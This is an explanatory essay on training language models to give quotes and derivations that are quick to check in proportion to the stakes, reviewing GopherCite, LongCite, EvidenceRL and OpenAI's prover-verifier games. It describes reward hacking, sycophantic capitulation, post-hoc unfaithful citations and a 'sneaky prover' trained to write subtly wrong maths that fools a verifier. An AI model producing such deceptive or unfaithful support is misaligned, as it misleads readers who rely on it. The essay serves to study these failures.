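# Training language models to give checkable support in proportion to the stakes

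## What it costs to check a claim, and why stakes matter

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent wrong answers that read much like their right ones. Developers have tried to help by making models show evidence, such as a link, a quoted passage, or a worked calculation. But evidence only protects readers who check it, and checking takes time. Models could therefore be trained to make their evidence quickest to check where a mistake would do the most harm. Researchers have worked on each part of this idea, but nobody seems to have built a system that combines them.

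Suppose two people ask a chatbot for the usual adult dose of a common antibiotic. One is writing a pub quiz and the other is a doctor about to write a prescription. Both get the same answer, with the same chance of being wrong. An error would cause a minor dispute at the quiz, but it could injure the doctor's patient.

The sentence giving the dose is a claim, a single statement in a model's output that can be true or false. Support is a source, quotation or derivation that the model attaches to a claim so that a reader can check it. The verification cost is the time, money and skill a reader needs to decide whether the claim is right. The stakes are the harm that follows if the claim is wrong and someone acts on it.

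Some claims can take much more work to check than others on the same subject. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured this work for logic puzzles by counting the fewest clues needed to refute a wrong answer. Within the same puzzle, the count could range from one clue for one question to sixteen for another. In the experiment, the model itself had to do the checking while a user insisted on the wrong answer. Models gave in to the user in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute the answer and in 29.7% when it took four or more.

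*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) lists four tasks for a human reader checking scientific work: finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and judging whether the evidence supports the claim. A good quotation locates the evidence but leaves most of the judging to the reader. The paper also points out that an author has to lay out an argument clearly only once, whereas every reader of a muddled argument has to reconstruct it.

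### When a check pays

A check is worth making if

chance the claim is wrong × chance the check catches it × loss if wrong > cost of the check.

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents. In an invented example, the model gets the dose wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of those errors, and the reader's time is worth £60 an hour, so ten minutes with a drug reference cost £10. A wrong quiz answer costs £1 and a wrong prescription costs £10,000 on average. Checking then saves the quiz-setter an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × £1, or 4p, and the doctor £400, so the £10 check is worthwhile only for the doctor.

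If the model attaches the exact line from the drug reference, the check takes ten seconds and costs about 17p. Checking still isn't worth it for the quiz, and it was already worth it for the prescription, though the doctor now saves about ten minutes. But the potential loss above which checking is worthwhile falls from £250 to about £4. A tutor putting the dose in a class handout, with perhaps £100 at risk, should therefore check it now, but shouldn't have when a check cost £10.

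| Use (all figures invented) | Chance wrong | Loss if wrong | Loss the check prevents | Worth ten minutes (£10)? | Worth ten seconds (17p)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 5% | £1 | £0.04 | No | No |
| Class handout | 5% | £100 | £4 | No | Yes |
| Prescription | 5% | £10,000 | £400 | Yes | Yes |
| Prescription, better model | 0.1% | £10,000 | £8 | No | Yes |

In the last row, the model errs only once in a thousand answers, and the ten-minute check is no longer worth the time even for a prescription. Yet that error rate would still affect many patients across a health system. The quotation makes checking worthwhile again. Better models may therefore make support that is quick to check more important at high stakes, because without it people would stop checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same pressure across an economy, where computing power keeps lowering the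 cost of producing work but checking still depends on scarce experts, so firms have a growing incentive to use unverified output.

The example overstates the value of the quotation because it assumes that the quick check catches as many errors as the slow one. The model chose the passage and may have left out the next line, about patients with kidney disease. If the quick check catches only 50% of errors, then at the 5% error rate the full ten minutes prevent a further £150 of expected loss for about £10 more, so the doctor should still open the reference. With the better model, the further gain is £3, so the quotation is enough. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this kind of comparison for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. A more thorough check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the loss from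 an error, times the chance that the incoming work is bad, times the increase in the chance of detecting bad work. The paper then scales this gain down by the chance that the agent makes a new mistake, which checking the input cannot prevent.

Checking also stops helping once the stakes pass a certain point. Doctors have long reasoned that a test is useful only if its result could change what they do, an idea that *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces to the threshold model Pauker and Kassirer described in 1975. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out what follows for AI agents deciding whether to rely on stored information. If the check is imperfect and the stakes are high enough, even a claim that passes is too risky to act on, so the agent should hold off without checking. In the invented example, a claim that passes the 80% check is still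 wrong about 1% of the time. If holding off costs £1,000, the doctor should not act on the claim when the potential loss is above roughly £96,000, whatever the result of the check.

Real answers also contain many claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reader who spot-checks a document that has an even chance of containing two false claims. To be 80% confident in a document that passes, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. This growing workload is a reason to choose which claims to check by their stakes. If every claim needs a full check, the tool may not be worth using. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students, one of whom gave up using chatbots to find papers because sorting real references from fake ones would take as long as searching. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly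 finds that a tool is worthwhile for regulated firms when extracting fields from documents, where checking takes far less effort than doing the work, but not where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

### Whether people follow the rule

When an experiment sets the rewards and the effort of checking, people tend to check an AI's answers more if the stakes are higher or checking is easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. They also accepted fewer when the AI's route was highlighted on the maze rather than written as a list of turns, which took more effort to follow. The written list did no better than no explanation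 at all. Solving mazes for small payments is very different from making decisions about prescriptions, but the experiment did show both effects.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model gives them, and 51% said they do so selectively, with stakes among their reasons. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 38.9% named important or high-stakes subjects as a reason to double-check.

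People check sources less often than they report. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked browsing in March 2025 and found that people clicked a source in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. Most searches are probably closer in stakes to the quiz than to the prescription, so a low rate is partly what the rule predicts. The results of a small study are more worrying. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of chatbot answers, and the students still hovered over or clicked the references less than 25% of the time, though they had nothing to lose by being wrong.

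Readers also have limited attention. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates readers who can spend only so much effort, and who then accept results they would have liked to check. These readers verified 34.5% of results, compared with 70.2% for simulated readers with unlimited effort. The parameters are assumptions rather than measurements of real people, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means ten minutes spent on one claim can leave a more dangerous one unchecked.

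### What "matching" means

Matching support to stakes means that the model puts more effort into its support as the stakes rise, so that checking is easy enough for readers to do it where it matters. The model may search longer, find the one decisive line, or lay out a derivation in steps that a reader can follow. Because the model does this extra work, important claims need not be harder to check. A quiz answer can be given without support, but an answer about a prescription should include the relevant line from the drug reference.

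An answer can have many citations and still be hard to check. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited AI answers to mental health questions in English and counted an average of 44.2 citations for questions about medication and 9.7 for questions about crisis resources. Having 44 links to open hardly helps someone worried about a drug interaction. Frequent citation doesn't indicate accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro had a citation rate of 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Warren and colleagues interviewed only eight people, who wanted excerpts tied to particular claims because excerpts reduce the work of checking. Developers know how to train models to provide excerpts. DeepMind, for instance, trained GopherCite to quote its evidence.

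Knowing the stakes is harder. The quiz-setter and the doctor may type the same words, and the model then has to infer from context how the answer will be used, ask, or assume the stakes are high. Some of the potential harm can be judged from the claim itself, since a wrong dose is more dangerous than a wrong brand name. VetScore, a measure that weights unsupported claims by the harm they could do, relies on this.

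### Four properties of a citation

When a model cites a source for a dose, four things may or may not hold: the source exists, it supports the claim, the claim is true, and the source led the model to the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these properties, which people often treat as one.

The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the web addresses that models cite into valid, unverifiable, hallucinated and dead, and reports hallucinated ones even among citations that models had selected from search results. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires reading it, because a real drug leaflet may give the dose only for children. A supported claim can still be false, since a model can accurately report an outdated leaflet.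 If a model quotes a passage verbatim, software can confirm by matching text that the passage is in the source, but not that the source is right.

Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a citation has the last property, which Wallat and colleagues call faithfulness. A model may state from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whichever retrieved document contains the word "Berlin". If that document happens to name Berlin as the capital, the citation looks the same as a faithful one.

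Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by having a model answer a question from five passages, copying four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asking again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% with a different model, counting only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer. Both tests were designed to provoke these switches, so the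 rates show how weak the link between claim and source can be, not how many everyday citations are bad.

Faithfulness matters least of the four to a reader who opens the source, because a passage that supports the dose does so however the model came to cite it. Unfaithful citations harm readers who don't open the source and take the link as a sign of care. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research. Such a reader lowers their estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong, the first number in the rule, without any evidence.

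### Where training comes in

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Later training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers, including whether it cites anything. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Reward hacking happens when a model learns to score well while failing at what the reward was meant to measure. Human ratings are vulnerable to this because people tend to favour answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have linked training on such ratings to models that give in to users. A reward for support that looks convincing could go wrong in the same way.

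Rewarding correct answers can also fail to improve the support for them. Khan and Bhuyan compared a 7-billion-parameter model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and the test would probably have detected a difference of about seven percentage points. The comparison covers only one small model family, but it suggests that developers who want good support will have to reward the support itself.

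A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the claims it gives a 90% chance are true. A calibrated model's confidence would give readers the first number in the rule, but confirming that a model is calibrated takes a lot of data. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates that calibration is about 4.7 times harder to verify than accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions. Verifying calibration also gets harder as errors become rarer.

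A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Khan and Bhuyan instructed their models to reply that way when the passages didn't provide enough support, and the models did so on 15% to 52% of questions. A developer can also give the model a confidence target and tell it to abstain when its probability of being right is below that target. A target of 60% might suit the quiz, but the doctor would want a much higher one.

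## GopherCite: training a model to quote its evidence

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher that answers a question and quotes a passage to support its answer. DeepMind rewarded the model for this support during training. The quotes were meant to save time for both users and the raters whose judgements trained the model. Gopher was far weaker than current models, so GopherCite's scores are out of date, but later developers have built on its design.

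### Keeping the quotes exact

GopherCite forwards the user's question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes a single string with three parts: a claim, the title of a document, and a quote from that document. Special characters mark where each part starts and stops. For example, when asked about Scooby-Doo, it gave the claim "A Great Dane dog", the title of the Scooby-Doo article, and a quoted sentence listing the show's teenagers and their talking Great Dane.

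A language model writes by picking one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. GopherCite can use any token while it writes the claim. While it writes the title, software allows only tokens that match the title of a document it has been reading. While it writes the quote, the software allows only tokens that form a continuous passage from those documents, so the model can choose which words to copy but can't change them. Menick and colleagues call this constrained sampling. Without it, the model copied perfectly only about 75% of the time after the first stage of training.

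Constrained sampling guarantees that the source exists, which is the easiest of the four properties of a citation to check. This rules out invented sources, which *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) investigates as a possible result of training on human preferences. But a quote can still mislead. The software lets the model jump from one passage to another, and some of the examples that the researchers gave Gopher did so, with an ellipsis marking the gap. The omitted text could contain an important exception.

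GopherCite writes its claim first and then finds a quote to support it. The documents are in its context throughout, so the claim may well come from them, but Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the model based its claim on the quote. GopherCite's citations may therefore lack what Wallat and colleagues call faithfulness.

### Teaching the model which quotes to choose

In 2022, the researchers needed people to judge whether a quote supported the claim. They first showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it produce tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Contractors picked out the good ones, and the researchers trained Gopher to imitate about 5,000 of them. This supervised fine-tuning took only 60 steps.

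Raters then compared pairs of answers. They marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could be supported without being plausible. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing. In the first round, the researchers accepted only 24 of 100 candidate raters, those who agreed with the researchers' own ratings at least 85% of the time.

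Raters were instructed to assume that the source was right and not to look anything up. Other things being equal, they were to prefer answers that needed less reading, for instance because the evidence was shorter. So the training already took the effort of checking an answer into account in 2022, but only as a secondary criterion and to the same degree for every question.

The researchers used 33,242 comparisons to train a reward model, a smaller language model that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer. Most of the comparisons came from raters. Others came from a fact-checking dataset, and some of these paired a claim with a random sentence presented as evidence, to train the reward model to score such pairs lower. The raters and the reward model had only the quote, not the rest of the document, so neither could detect when the next line changed the quote's meaning. Training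 therefore gave GopherCite no incentive to include that line.

The reward model had three uses. In reinforcement learning, its score was the reward, minus penalties for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model and for misquoting. The misquoting penalty was included because the constrained sampling software was still a prototype. In reranking, GopherCite generated up to 64 answers to a question and showed the user only the one with the highest score. The score also determined when GopherCite should abstain.

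### How well it worked

Menick and colleagues counted an answer as high quality if raters found it plausible and supported. They tested GopherCite on 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 questions from ELI5. The ELI5 questions come from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and call for longer explanations.

| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
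| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answers with evidence | 83.5% | no comparable set |

With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly six to eight percentage points. Even so, reranking clearly helped more than reinforcement learning. Reranking raised the fine-tuned model's score on Natural Questions by about 30 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 10. Combining the two did no better there than reranking alone, perhaps because reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, leaving fewer good ones to choose from.

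Reranking takes a lot of compute, since the model has to write 64 answers to deliver one. But the developer can choose the number of answers separately for each question. Drawing one answer for the pub quiz and 64 for the prescription would be a simple way to match compute to the stakes. Menick and colleagues didn't try this, and drew the same number for every question in a given test.

GopherCite abstained whenever its best answer scored below a threshold. When the researchers set the threshold to skip the lowest-scoring 30% of questions, more than 90% of the remaining answers on Natural Questions were high quality, and more than 80% on ELI5. The Natural Questions figure is higher than the one for human answers in the table, but the human answers covered every question, including the hard ones. A hospital could set a stricter threshold than a quiz app, but the score only predicts how raters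 will judge an answer, not what happens if the answer is wrong.

### Supported but false

GopherCite did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to tempt people into repeating popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative when they compared the claims with a list of trusted answers. The original Gopher, which gave no quotes, scored 21.2%, so learning to quote hardly affected whether the claims were true.

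GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page describing the company's slogan. It also said that firemen "burn" houses containing controversial books, quoting a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotes are genuine. The raters' comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true but thought the quotes supported them.

Menick and colleagues also identified a problem that better instructions wouldn't solve. Hardly anyone writes a web page to say that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model that has to quote something has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did better when someone had debunked the myth. For example, it correctly said that people use all of their brain and quoted an article refuting the idea that they use only 10%. Rewarding support pulls a model towards what people have written down, which only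 partly overlaps with the truth.

Anyone who reads the quote will see the Red Bull error at once, because the quote mentions a slogan. A quote from an outdated drug leaflet contains no such clue, so a quick check is most misleading when the source is wrong in a way that the quoted passage doesn't reveal.

The researchers listed other cases where a single quote isn't enough. A model might cite one striking study and leave out several failed replications. Some claims also follow from many facts that no single passage states together. For example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is easy to believe, but supporting it directly would require evidence of every president's occupation.

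### WebGPT and LaMDA

A few months earlier, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could run searches, follow links and save extracts, and it then wrote its answer from those extracts. GopherCite works in the reverse order, writing the answer before the quote. The references in WebGPT served a similar purpose, letting raters judge accuracy without doing their own research. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

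WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. This gap can't be credited to the way WebGPT quoted, because the two teams started from different models and used different rating procedures. WebGPT had also learned from people who sometimes dodged a question, while GopherCite almost always tried to answer, and TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true.

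LaMDA, a Google chatbot from the same period, supported its answers with only a web address. Menick and colleagues pointed out that this leaves users to verify the answers themselves. GopherCite quotes its evidence, so users at least don't have to search for the relevant passage.

### Citing each sentence

GopherCite gave one quote for a whole answer, which suits a single fact but not a page of analysis. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer questions about long documents and cite the relevant sentences after each statement. The models give sentence numbers instead of copying text, so software can display the original sentences and the models can't misquote them.

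The researchers built the training data without human raters. An existing model read a long document, wrote a question about it and answered the question. Search software then found chunks of the document related to each sentence of the answer, and the model marked which chunks supported which statements. Next, the model narrowed each chunk down to the sentences that supported the statement. The researchers discarded any answer in which fewer than a fifth of the statements had a citation, because they assumed the model had written it largely from memory. This left 44,600 examples, which they used to fine-tune two small models.

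The better of the two scored 72.0 for citation quality, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o, a much larger model. The score combines how fully the citations support the statements with how many of the citations are relevant. GPT-4o was also the judge, but human raters ranked the three models they examined in the same order. The small model's cited passages were also much shorter, averaging 85 tokens compared with 220 for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues use length to measure how hard a citation is to check. This is cruder than timing readers, but it also detects when a model gets a high score by citing the entire document.

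Citing sources can make answers less correct. Asking GPT-4o to add citations as it wrote lowered its correctness score from 78.2 to 69.4. Training removed this drop for the small models. The better one scored 71.7, compared with 67.6 for the same model trained on the same questions and answers without the citations.

### Rewarding evidence directly

By 2026, several groups were using reinforcement learning with automatic rewards for evidence. Khan and Bhuyan's results had suggested that rewarding correct answers would not be enough, and *MCite-RL* (2026) reports similar evidence. In that study, when a model was trained without a reward for citing sources, its citations became slightly more precise but soon stopped improving, while a model trained with such a reward kept improving.

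Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to diagnose heart conditions from the records of intensive-care patients and to answer bar exam questions. Their reward is

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding.

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The format term is 1 if software can parse the output. For the heart cases, the correctness term is the share of the model's diagnoses that match the patient's record. For each section of the record, a separate model estimates the probability that the section implies the stated reasoning and the probability that it contradicts it. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score for each section, and the score furthest from zero, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, becomes the grounding term.

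An invented example shows how heavily this reward weights evidence. Suppose a model gets two of five diagnoses right and its reasoning fits the record well, scoring 0.9 for grounding. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 + 1.8 = 3.2. Another answer gets all five right, but the record contradicts its reasoning, so it scores 0.1 for grounding. Its reward is 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. The developers plainly didn't want lucky guesses, though a patient might prefer the second answer because its diagnoses are correct.

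Accuracy and grounding improved together. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the accuracy score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.3% and 49.1 on the same measures, so the reward mainly improved support. On the bar exam questions, the evidence supported 67.6% of an 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers, up from 32.8%.

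The gains in support are probably somewhat inflated, because the tests used the same kind of score that the model was trained to raise. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because a separate model judged whether the diagnoses were correct. The reward also depends only on the strongest result, so if one section of the record firmly supports the reasoning and another contradicts it slightly less firmly, the contradiction has no effect on the reward. These results don't show whether clinicians would check such reasoning.

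### More evidence, more reading

A reward can also encourage a model to cover all the evidence, which GopherCite's single quotes could not do. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, worked with long documents containing tables and figures. Their model answers a question and gives verbatim quotes, and retrieval software finds the part of the page that best matches each quote. A judge model then gives marks out of five for the correctness of the answer, the relevance of the evidence and its coverage. The reward is

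reward = (correctness ÷ 5) × (relevance + coverage) ÷ 10.

The formula multiplies the two parts, so a completely wrong answer scores 0 even if its evidence is good. A fully correct answer rated 4 for relevance and 2 for coverage scores 0.6.

After training, the model found 51.3% of the necessary evidence, up from 39.9%, but it did so by citing more. The average number of citations per answer rose from 2.1 to 4.6, and the share that matched evidence marked by human annotators fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When the researchers cut the trained model's citations back to the original number, it found no more of the evidence than before. An independent judge model rated the trained model's evidence as more relevant overall, so the extra citations weren't just padding. But a reader who wants to check an answer has more than twice as many passages to look at, and the reward doesn't account for that time.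 Other developers directly reward the number and spacing of citations.

This system also lacks GopherCite's safeguard against misquoting. The software matches every quote to a place on the page, even if the model made the quote up, so an invented quote can point to a plausible-looking paragraph.

### No reward for higher stakes

None of the reward formulas above depends on the stakes. Tamo and colleagues chose medicine and law because errors there have serious consequences, but their reward counts a missed emergency the same as a missed minor condition. Other recent rewards don't vary with the stakes either. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, always bases 60% of its citation reward on citation quality and 40% on formatting. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for finding the paper that a scientific author had cited and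 0 otherwise, whatever claim the citation was meant to support. This raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8%.

The closest to an exception is *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers identified five kinds of detail in safety regulations that a model can easily get wrong with serious consequences: limits, units, scope, strength of obligation and conditions. They trained models on pairs of answers that differed in just one such detail, such as 70 megapascals in the correct answer and 75 in the other. Another part of the training, with a fixed weight, taught the models to quote the relevant text. Errors in these details fell by 42% to 61% compared with other methods.

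This directs training towards details that matter more than most, but it doesn't distinguish among them. Each kind of error made up a fifth of the training pairs. Writing 70 bar for 70 megapascals understates a pressure tenfold, but the method treats it the same as a harmless slip in scope. In principle, a developer could easily replace a fixed weight, such as the 2 in EvidenceRL's formula, with one that grows with the potential harm, but working out that weight for each claim would be hard.

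### Building answers around quotes

Changing the interface could also make checking easier. *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, a forum post from May 2026, observes that people rarely open citation links because doing so is a nuisance. It proposes that an AI asked a factual question should find a primary source and answer with an exact quote and enough context to make the meaning clear. The reader could expand the quote into the full document with one click, and cheap AI models would check that the wording was accurate. Developers would make finding primary sources one of the main skills they train.

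The author also suggests that when the stakes are higher, a stronger model should look for evidence for and against the claim, again in exact quotes. This is close to matching support to stakes, although the author's example of high stakes is original intellectual work rather than the risk of harm. So far the proposal is only a set of written instructions for Claude, shared in the post, and nobody has trained a model on it.

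A commenter objected that quoting works only if someone has already written the answer at the right level for the reader. People often want a model to explain, summarise or reason about something new, which leaves no passage to quote. The author agreed that most of what people want from these models is of this kind, and replied that the model should then retrieve sources, write a synthesis and check it against them, keeping the originals at most one click away. It should also label its own inferences so that readers don't attribute them to a source.

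The reply deals with only part of the objection. If a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together for a patient with kidney disease, the model might quote a correct line about each drug and still draw the wrong conclusion. Quotes make the premises easy to check and labels show where the reasoning starts, but the doctor still has to check the reasoning. Menick and colleagues noted in 2022 that some claims need an argument for why they follow from the evidence.

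### Limits on quotation length

Commenters on the post also raised a practical obstacle to quoting. One said that, as they understood it, the major chatbots quote very sparingly because their developers fear copyright lawsuits. Another reported that Claude's instructions on its website forbade quotes of more than 15 words, and cited Claude's own description of the rule. A third posted excerpts said to come from the instructions for both Claude and ChatGPT. The post's author said this explained why getting Claude to quote at length had taken so much trial and error.

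A model's description of its own instructions isn't strong evidence, but the claim about Claude has better support. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a leaked copy of the search instructions for an earlier version of Claude, which Anthropic had not published. The instructions allowed one quote per response, of fewer than 15 words, and gave copyright as the reason. Anthropic does publish its main instructions for Claude. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that the September 2026 version tells the model not to reproduce passages from books and articles, even in part. The published text still doesn't include the rules for web search and citations. For ChatGPT, the only evidence is the excerpt in the comments.

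If the 15-word limit still applies, it rules out much of what this research trains models to do. The passages cited in LongCite were short by the standards of 2024 but still several times longer than 15 words. A bare dose would fit within the limit, but a dose with its exceptions for children, pregnancy and kidney disease usually wouldn't, and mistakes about the exceptions are the most dangerous. A product could instead open the source at the right passage rather than copy it, as the forum author's instructions do where the web page allows, but the reader would then have to click, which people seldom do.

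## Prover-verifier training: making derivations easier to check

Some claims, such as a dose adjusted to one patient's weight and kidney function, appear in no source, so the model has to support them with a derivation instead of a quotation. A doctor checks the derivation by following the steps from the leaflet's formula to the dose. This may take seconds or minutes, depending on how the model wrote the steps.

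Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training can make a model's derivations easier or harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems. Leading models now solve such problems easily, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but researchers are still building on the method.

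### Right answers, unreadable working

The researchers first trained a model by rewarding it whenever its final answer was right, regardless of whether anyone could follow the working. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often working through a problem in several ways. Eventually they became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still mostly right.

To measure the damage, the researchers hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct. The judges had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who accepted everything would have scored about 50%. The researchers excluded four judges who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements.

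The paper plots the judges' accuracy without stating the figures. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They also took longer to reach correct verdicts. Accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where readers most need to be able to check its work.

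### The prover-verifier game

The proposed remedy was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scored how likely each one was to be correct. The verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, stood in for a human reader who couldn't solve the problem alone but might be able to follow a clear solution.

The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Training ran in rounds, each with two phases:

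1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The solutions came from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They then trained a fresh prover against that verifier with reinforcement learning, in both roles.

The next verifier's training data therefore included the tricks that had fooled the previous one, labelled as wrong, so the sneaky prover had to find new tricks.

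The reward depended on *s*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role:

- reward = *s* if *s* is positive and the solution fits the role;
- reward = −*s* if *s* is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- reward = −1 if *s* is zero or negative.

A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. In an invented example, the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 1. The first is correct and earns 1. The second is wrong and earns −0.2. The last two earn −1 whether or not they are correct, so a correct solution with unconvincing working earns less than a wrong one with fairly convincing working.

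Kirchner and colleagues put persuasion first because the opposite priority worked badly. When they tried it, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of finding the mistake.

Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but by the third round some solutions were quite subtle. One correctly added up the area to be painted, 1,150 square feet, and divided it by the 400 square feet a gallon covers, but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore called for four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps followed correctly from that error.

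In theory, the game leads to completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues proved that both hold at equilibrium in an idealised game, where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as possible. Real training only approximates this. Sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier, but until the fourth round the researchers could still train some that did.

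### What the human judges found

By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. They also reached correct verdicts faster than in earlier rounds. The game therefore kept solutions readable as the model improved, but didn't make them easier to judge than the starting model's.

OpenAI reports that the helpful prover, which was trained to be readable as well as correct, gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

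The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense, and with one as large as itself, it wrote accurate solutions that were hard to read, although poor training settings may have contributed to both failures. A developer would probably need a verifier whose limits resemble those of the intended reader, which would mean a weaker verifier for patients than for pharmacists, who can follow more.

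There is weaker evidence that the sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot. It comes from a pilot study with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

The method needs problems with known answers, because both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depend on them. Few of a doctor's harder questions have known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that models trained on problems with known answers would also write clearly about other problems, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

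### Separating the solution from the explanation

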